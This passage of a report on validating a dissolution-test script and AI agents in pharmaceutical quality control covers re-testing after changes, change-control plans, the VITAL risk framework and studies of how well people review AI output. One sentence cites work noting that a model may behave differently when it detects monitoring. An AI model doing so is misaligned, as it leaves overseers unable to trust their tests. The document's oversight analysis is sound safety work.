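A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a company repeats after changes to check whether everything that used to work still does. For the dissolution script, it could contain the acceptance tests, a case for every defect found so far, and several hundred old result files with checked verdicts. Plain code can run all of these in seconds, so the laboratory might as well run the complete suite after every technical change and use the dependency graph mainly to decide what people have to review.

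As with the acceptance tests, the expected verdicts can't come from the script's own output, because the suite would then report a correct repair as a fault.

*RADE* recommends supplementing the fixed set of tests with a new set for each update, using different inputs. The laboratory could take these inputs from the latest month's files and add new values near the limits.

The suite needs a different pass mark for a bounded model call because the same input can give different answers. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the tests by risk and setting a separate threshold for each group. If the new model misses any threshold, the company holds back the update, even if the average score is high. Their example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database tests, 100% correct formatting and no security violations.

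The monthly summary could use three groups: remarks about timing, remarks about equipment and routine entries. The laboratory could accept many errors in the routine entries, since an extra one does no harm, but almost none in the equipment remarks, where a missing fault might. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many repetitions are enough. Their trial covered only 25 prompts with three to five runs each, so the grouping is more convincing than any of the numbers.

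### The same prompt with a newer model

If a better model writes a replacement script from the original prompt, the result is a new procedure. The new model may split the work differently, load another library or handle a missing value in another way. The reviewer read the old script, and the boundary tests partly reflect that script's weak points.

If a regenerated script passes the old test suite, that is good evidence that it works, but the old script's approval doesn't cover it. Using the earlier figures for how often scripts have defects and how often tests miss them, a script that passes still has a 0.8% chance of being wrong. A laboratory that regenerates its script with eight successive models has roughly a 6% chance of putting at least one defective version into use. If it keeps the first script, that chance stays at 0.8%, and an undiscovered defect becomes less likely as people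 use the script and report problems. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but regenerating a script that is already correct can't make it more correct.

A changed requirement or a Python version that loses support can justify writing new code. Even then, it is usually better to have the agent edit the existing file, because the reviewer can compare the two versions and read ten changed lines instead of a hundred new ones. The requirement and the tests still exist, so a second validation is less work than the first. If a regenerated file has the same hash as the old one, the two are identical and the file needs no new approval.

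### A decision table

The draft annexes don't specify which test to run after which change. The table below is a proposal for a procedure that supports batch decisions but makes its bounded call in a non-critical step. The owner is the person named at release, and the process expert is the analyst who approved the requirement.

| Change | Affected evidence | Minimum re-test | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
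| New version of the author model; code kept | None | None; record the reason | Owner |
| New model behind a bounded call | Evidence for that step | Labelled set with repeated runs, results by risk group, output format, one complete run | Technical reviewer and process expert |
| New model or harness for the calling agent | Selection and arguments | Requests that should and should not lead to a call; access rights | Owner; also the quality unit if the agent supplies a critical input |
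| Agent edits or regenerates the code | All evidence that depends on the changed code | Code review, full suite, fresh tests, new release | Technical reviewer and quality unit |
| New library, interpreter or image | Tests in the old environment | Full suite in the new image | Technical reviewer and quality unit |
| New instrument format or interface | File reading and input guards | Real files from the new version, including faulty ones | Technical reviewer and process expert; quality unit if the code changes |
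| New Q for an existing product | One entry in the controlled table | Second person checks the entry; boundary tests at the new limits | Process expert and quality unit |
| New acceptance table or rounding rule | The requirement and everything based on it | New requirement, then review and tests of all affected code | Process expert, technical reviewer and quality unit |
| New product of the same kind | The list of permitted products | Check of the entry and units; boundary tests at its limits | Process expert and quality unit |
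| New site or kind of product | The intended use | Comparison with the requirement; local files with known verdicts; new code and validation if the rules differ | Process expert and quality unit |

Suppose that in one year the model vendor releases six new versions, the laboratory rebuilds the image four times to apply security patches, the instrument's maker updates its software once, and the company adds two products and changes Q for a third.

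The six model releases require no tests, because the instrument's software starts the script and no model runs inside it. Each of the four rebuilds requires a run of the full suite. For the three changes to the product table, a second person checks each entry and the laboratory runs a few boundary tests.

The instrument update takes more work because the new software records two decimals. The script accepts only one, so it correctly stops. The process expert changes the requirement, an agent edits the part that reads the file, and a reviewer compares the old and new code. The boundary values of 84.4 and 84.5 are no longer enough, so the tester adds 84.49 and 84.50. Of the fourteen changes, only this one produces a new version of the code.

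### Approving a class of changes in advance

Four nearly identical approvals for security patches seem wasteful. Makers of medical devices with AI functions can avoid such repetition with a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes future changes in its application to market the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan has three parts, shown here with a possible use for the dissolution script.

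| Part | Content of a device maker's plan | Possible content for the dissolution script |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate | Security releases within the same Python version; script and modules unchanged |
| Modification protocol | Methods for developing, testing and introducing the changes, with acceptance criteria | Rebuild the image, run the full suite, require every expected verdict, keep the old image available |
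| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Closes security holes; may affect number handling or file reading; compare with the first approved image once a year |

In slides on the policy, the FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible tumours with the help of a drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels. The maker retrains the software, processing becomes 20% faster and performance stays equivalent, so the maker doesn't need to submit a new application. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, it does need to submit one, because the plan doesn't include that change. Changes under a plan must also keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

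The FDA intended these plans for medical devices, so a drug maker can't cite one as permission to change laboratory software. A device maker uses a plan to avoid a new agency review, which a laboratory script doesn't need. The laboratory would save only repeated internal approvals, and it would still have to record every change. Its own quality unit would judge the plan, with no outside check until an inspection. The plan would be useful mainly because the laboratory would have to set the limits before anyone is in a hurry to install an update.

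Security patches suit such a plan well, as do new products of the same kind whose Q falls within the range the tests cover. A plan could also allow a new model to produce the labels for the monthly summary if it meets the threshold for every group. "Any improvement by the agent" would be too broad, since nobody can say in advance which tests would suffice.

### Whether "validate once" is an empty phrase

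A company that re-tests something every month has arguably not validated it just once. Liu and colleagues expect an agent's skills to change within hours to weeks, and the software that governs them within days to months. If every change led to a full validation, the company would never finish validating.

For the plain script, though, only eight of the year's fourteen changes led to tests. The script was not literally validated "once", but the word is fair in that doubling the number of verdicts would probably not add any tests.

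The sceptic has a better case against pre-approving routine changes. After thirty successful patches, the reviewer may sign the thirty-first without reading the result, and changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Comparing the system each year with the first approved image helps catch this cumulative harm. Careless review is harder to prevent, and requiring more signatures would probably make it worse.

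The phrase fits much less well when a hosted model does part of the work. The vendor then decides when the company has to re-validate, and an unannounced change can make the company's evidence out of date. The problem is worst when an agent works out every verdict itself, because each new model version can affect all of its verdicts and the laboratory has no unchanged code to fall back on.

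## Choosing which checks remain on every run

A laboratory that has validated its dissolution script could still have someone check each verdict before it counts. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on which errors people can find this way and how often they find them.

### The case for validating the path

The fullest argument for examining the runs themselves comes from the drug industry. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to validate agents that help plan and run clinical trials. They work at AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing rules and standards, and interviewed 18 experts.

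Their main claim is that a company must validate the path an agent takes as well as its output. The path includes the agent's plan, the data it retrieves, the tools it calls, and what one agent passes to another. Suppose a group of agents ranks hospitals as sites for a trial. One agent reads the trial protocol correctly and another finds the right enrolment history, but the data they pass on leave out each hospital's current capacity. The ranking looks sensible, and a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell that capacity was left out.

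*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes that people have to supervise agents while they work. Agents decide their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand, and testing long sequences thoroughly costs more than most companies can afford.

Under VITAL, a company first rates the agent's autonomy, *A*, from 1 for looking up information to 10 for changing its own decision rules. It then multiplies this by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how much they could affect patients:

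*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient).

An agent that weighs competing trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which is "very high". The higher the score, the more testing, logging and monitoring the agent needs. The tests include repeated runs, hostile inputs and expert review of recorded paths. In routine use, the company logs every run in enough detail to reconstruct it later.

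Burugupalli and colleagues applied VITAL to four workflows, two abstracted from real AstraZeneca systems and two illustrative. They acknowledge that this does not yet show how well VITAL works as a validation method. They plan to evaluate it on three to five systems for 12 to 18 months, and may measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk level and how many known failures the tests detect. The risk levels are also less certain than the formula makes them look, since three of the four workflows moved down a level when they used smaller multipliers.

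Dietrich (2026) adds in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* that validation assumes a system will behave in use as it did under test, but a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

### Which reasons apply to a frozen script

The argument for validating the path is convincing when the job is choosing trial sites. That takes fresh judgement each time, so a company could not turn the whole job into fixed code. But most of the reasons for doing so apply only when an agent chooses its own path, which doesn't happen inside the plain dissolution script.

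| Reason to examine each run | Plain dissolution script |
|---|---|
| The same request can lead to different steps | Does not apply in a fixed environment |
| Nobody can list every path beforehand | Does not apply; a reviewer can read every branch |
| A model update can change behaviour | Does not apply to the script |
| The agent may use the wrong tool or data source | Applies only to an agent that calls the script |
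| The data may be incomplete or out of date | Applies |
| A plausible result may hide an earlier error | Applies to errors in the data and to faults that validation missed |

Burugupalli and colleagues accept conventional validation as evidence for the deterministic parts of a system if it covers the current configuration and use, but not as evidence of how an agent will behave. A company could therefore freeze the calculations in a larger workflow and examine only the steps where an agent still makes choices. Both AstraZeneca systems already combine language models with deterministic analysis tools.

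The work can still be high-risk after a script replaces the agent. VITAL gives rule-based classification an autonomy score of 4. If releasing a batch counts as safety-critical, the patient factor is 3 and the script scores at least 12. A separate rule for safety-critical uses then raises its risk level to "very high". An agent acting freely on the same job, with an autonomy score of 8, would be "critical". The script still needs thorough validation, but the company can do nearly all of it before the first run.

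### Less testing in exchange for human review

The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 lets a company rely partly on human review instead of testing when a person uses a model's output to make a decision. If the company has tested the model less for this reason, clause 3.3 requires it to describe the person's responsibility as part of the intended use and to monitor the person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records of the reviews. It adds that somebody may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

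Suppose a company has a static model that spots chipped tablets in photographs, but too few photographs of rare defects to test it fully. It could have an inspector look at every photograph, but it would then need evidence that the inspector notices when the model is wrong. In his Pharmaceutical Online column, Bhandari calls this the harder part of relying on human review in place of some testing, since most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

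Allowing less testing when a person reviews the output doesn't permit language models in critical work, and neither clause applies to the plain script. Still, anyone who proposes to test the script less because "an analyst looks at it anyway" is relying on human review in the same way and should have the same evidence.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known wrong results in the material they review and counting how many they find. It then removes any they missed before anyone can use them. Even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 40 of them, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

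PIC/S also suggests that a model could mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Reviewers can then focus on a few difficult cases, though they will not see the cases where the model is confident and wrong.

### How well people review a model's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python worked with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers succeeded in 57% of the tasks with a defect, and beginners in 17%.

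Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the drop is worrying for routine review, because a reviewer whose agent is wrong in 2% of runs sees about 49 correct results for every wrong one.

Medical studies show that a wrong suggestion can also mislead experts who would have been right on their own. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to a working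 system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

Expert reviewers can catch some errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experienced teachers assessed an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after the researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. The teachers' agreement ratings distinguished wrong scores from right ones with an AUC of 0.77, meaning they would correctly order a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

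Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians deleted a treatment that the model had invented, and the least experienced left it in. A clinician who treated the patient can compare a note with what happened, but somebody who sees only "pass" on a screen has nothing to compare it with. A useful check of a dissolution verdict therefore has to start from the raw results.

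Showing reviewers the steps an agent took doesn't necessarily help them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants found fewer errors with a flowchart of the process than with the other two experimental displays. The final design helped people find errors faster but hardly made them more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. VITAL's logs are still valuable for investigating a failure, but they are weaker protection if a busy person has to read one after every run.

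AI models can do some of the reviewing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, and checking them could take up much of the time that the models save.

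More effort generally finds more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up lines of a company's accounts to check a draft. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes) than on the ones they got wrong (5.8 minutes), although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

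These weaknesses also affect the single review before a frozen script goes into use, since its reviewer may be just as confident and wrong. But a laboratory can spend a whole afternoon on one script, run several sets of tests and have a second person read it, which it could not do for each of two thousand verdicts a year.

### Errors that no single result reveals

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error that looks reasonable in every individual case. For example, the deviation classifier described earlier never rated anything at the packaging site as high-risk, and only a comparison of the sites exposed this.

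Some arithmetic shows why the comparison worked. If one deviation in ten is normally high-risk, a single "medium" rating is unremarkable, but the chance that sixty deviations in a row include no high-risk one is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. A packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations, so the pattern doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, but it is a reason to reread the sixty reports.

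Three clauses of the draft Annex 22 could have helped find the error sooner. Under clause 3.2, companies would divide the expected inputs into groups where relevant, for instance by site, and PIC/S wants each group in the test data. Under clause 10.3, companies would regularly monitor a model's performance by comparing some of its results with answers known to be right. Under clause 10.4, they would monitor whether the inputs still fall within the range the model was meant for. Reports from a packaging site that never used the word "sterile" would have stood out in such a check.

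A plain script doesn't get worse with use, so monitoring the inputs is the most useful of these for the dissolution script. The laboratory could plot the average result, the share of batches that pass at S1 and the number of refused files, separately for each product, instrument and site. The plots would also reveal the error in the earlier example, where an instrument update made the script correct every result for sample volume twice.

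Suppose the double correction raises each result by one point. No single file would look odd, because tablets differ by more than that. If a product's batch averages normally have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the average of forty batches has a standard error of 1.8/√40, or about 0.3 points. A one-point shift is more than three times that and would be clearly visible on a chart.

Trends are less useful for catching rare faults, so the laboratory needs to recheck individual verdicts to find those. An analyst should work out each verdict from the raw data before seeing the script's, because the mammogram study suggests that people who see a wrong answer are more likely to agree with it. Checking two random verdicts a week, or 104 a year, gives a 65% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of batches within a year. For the rounding fault, which affects about one batch in 2,000, the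 chance is only about 5%.

A better sample includes every batch with a value within half a point of a threshold where the verdict changes. With the tablet results assumed in the rounding example, about ten batches a year would qualify at S1, including every S1 batch that the rounding fault affects. The laboratory would therefore find the fault with about ten checks a year, provided that an affected batch turned up.

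### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Checking every run of an agent leaves a different pattern of errors from freezing a procedure. In an illustrative comparison over 10,000 runs each, the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. The frozen procedure has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault, which would affect 1% of inputs, and nobody reviews its results.

| | Agent, every run reviewed | Frozen procedure, no review |
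|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 5 on average |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 5 on average |
| Likely pattern | About 40 errors of various kinds | 95% chance of none, 5% chance of about 100 of one kind |

The frozen procedure leaves one eighth as many errors on average. If reviewers caught only 39% of the agent's errors, as in the programming study, about 120 would remain. But the comparison depends heavily on how good the validation is. If validation left a 40% chance of a hidden fault instead of 5%, both approaches would leave 40 errors on average.

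An average of five wrong verdicts also does not show the one case in twenty with a hundred, which a manager may fear most. A hundred errors of one kind could all affect the same product and patients, but they are easier to find and correct. If the company rechecks 300 of the 10,000 results at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and it can then trace the rest through the audit trail.

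With 25 rechecks a month, the company would need four months on average to find the fault, and by then the procedure would have given about 33 wrong verdicts. Some of the tablets might already be with patients. This is a good reason to do more rechecks in the first months after a release and fewer later.

### When validation costs less than review

Checking items one by one is expensive. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that American pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying and dispensing medicines, worth roughly $39,000 to $62,000 per pharmacist each year. In the paper's experiment, 30 pharmacists compared pictures of pills with and without AI advice, and looked at the pictures longer when the advice was wrong.

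In its first year, a frozen procedure is cheaper than reviewing every run if

*N* × *s* > *V* + *kR*.

Here *N* is the number of runs a year, *s* the review cost saved per run, *V* the cost of validation, *R* the cost of one re-validation and *k* the number of re-validations a year. With *V* = €20,000, *R* = €5,000, *k* = 2 and *s* = €4, the right side is €30,000 and the company breaks even at 7,500 runs. In later years it has already paid for the validation, so 2,500 runs a year are enough. Trooskens and colleagues calculated a break-even of about 17 transactions, but they counted only tokens.

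With these figures, the dissolution laboratory would lose money on validation because it has only about 2,000 runs a year. But the validation cost is too high for a hundred-line script, and the review cost is too low. Suppose validation takes ten working days and costs €6,000, each of two re-validations costs €1,000, and an analyst needs ten minutes, or €10, to recalculate a verdict. If the remaining rechecks and charts cost €1 per run, the laboratory saves €9 per run and recovers the €8,000 total after about 890 runs. Validation would rarely be worthwhile for a procedure that runs twenty times a year, so it is simpler to have somebody check each result.

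The condition leaves out the cost of errors. In the comparison above, the reviewed agent gives a wrong result in 0.4% of runs and the frozen procedure in 0.05% on average. If each wrong result costs €1,000, freezing saves a further €3.50 per run, and the break-even in the first example falls from 7,500 runs to 4,000.

When errors are very expensive, it may be worth checking every verdict of a frozen script as well. In an example from *Counting the Bandages*, checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. By the same reasoning, a €10 check on a script that is wrong in 0.05% of runs is worthwhile if an average error costs more than €20,000. A bad batch on the market could cost far more than that, while an unnecessary second stage of testing takes a few hours.

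For a laboratory in that position, a second script is a more sensible check than a tired analyst. A different model or a person writes it from the requirement, both scripts run on every batch, and an analyst reviews only the batches where their results disagree. The rechecks by hand are still needed because the two scripts may share an error, as the experiments with independently written programs showed. Once the second script exists, though, using it to check every run takes little extra work.

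### Checks for each form of procedure

The table lists a reasonable set of checks for each form of procedure. Under the current draft of Annex 22, a company in the EU could use the last three forms only for non-critical work. The review intervals are suggestions, and a change that triggers re-validation may require an earlier review.

| Form | Automatic checks on every run | Sampling and trending | Periodic review | Human review of results |
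|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code, started by other software | Input guards and version check; a second script if errors are very costly | Random and near-limit rechecks; trends by product, instrument and site | Yearly | Refused files only |
| Plain code, called by an agent | The same, plus a comparison of the agent's inputs with the master records | The same, plus a search for results with no matching run | Yearly | Every run where no record exists to check the inputs against |
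| Code with a bounded model call | Input guards and a check of the answer's format | Rechecks of the model's answers by risk group; trends in how often it gives each answer | Every three months | Every answer until rechecks show an acceptable error rate, then uncertain cases |
| Written instructions | Limits on access; a log of each step | Repeated runs on known cases; trends in results and skipped steps | Every three months | Every result that somebody will act on |
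| Free agent | Limits on access; a full log of the path | Expert review of some paths; planted errors to test the reviewers | Every three months | Every result that somebody will act on, with checks during the run before any action that is hard to undo |

The plain dissolution script produces about forty verdicts a week. Each week, an analyst recalculates two of them at random and reads the five files that the script refused because of a remark. About once every five weeks, the analyst also recalculates a near-limit result. At ten minutes for each verdict and two for each remark, these checks take about half an hour a week. Recalculating all forty verdicts would take nearly seven hours.
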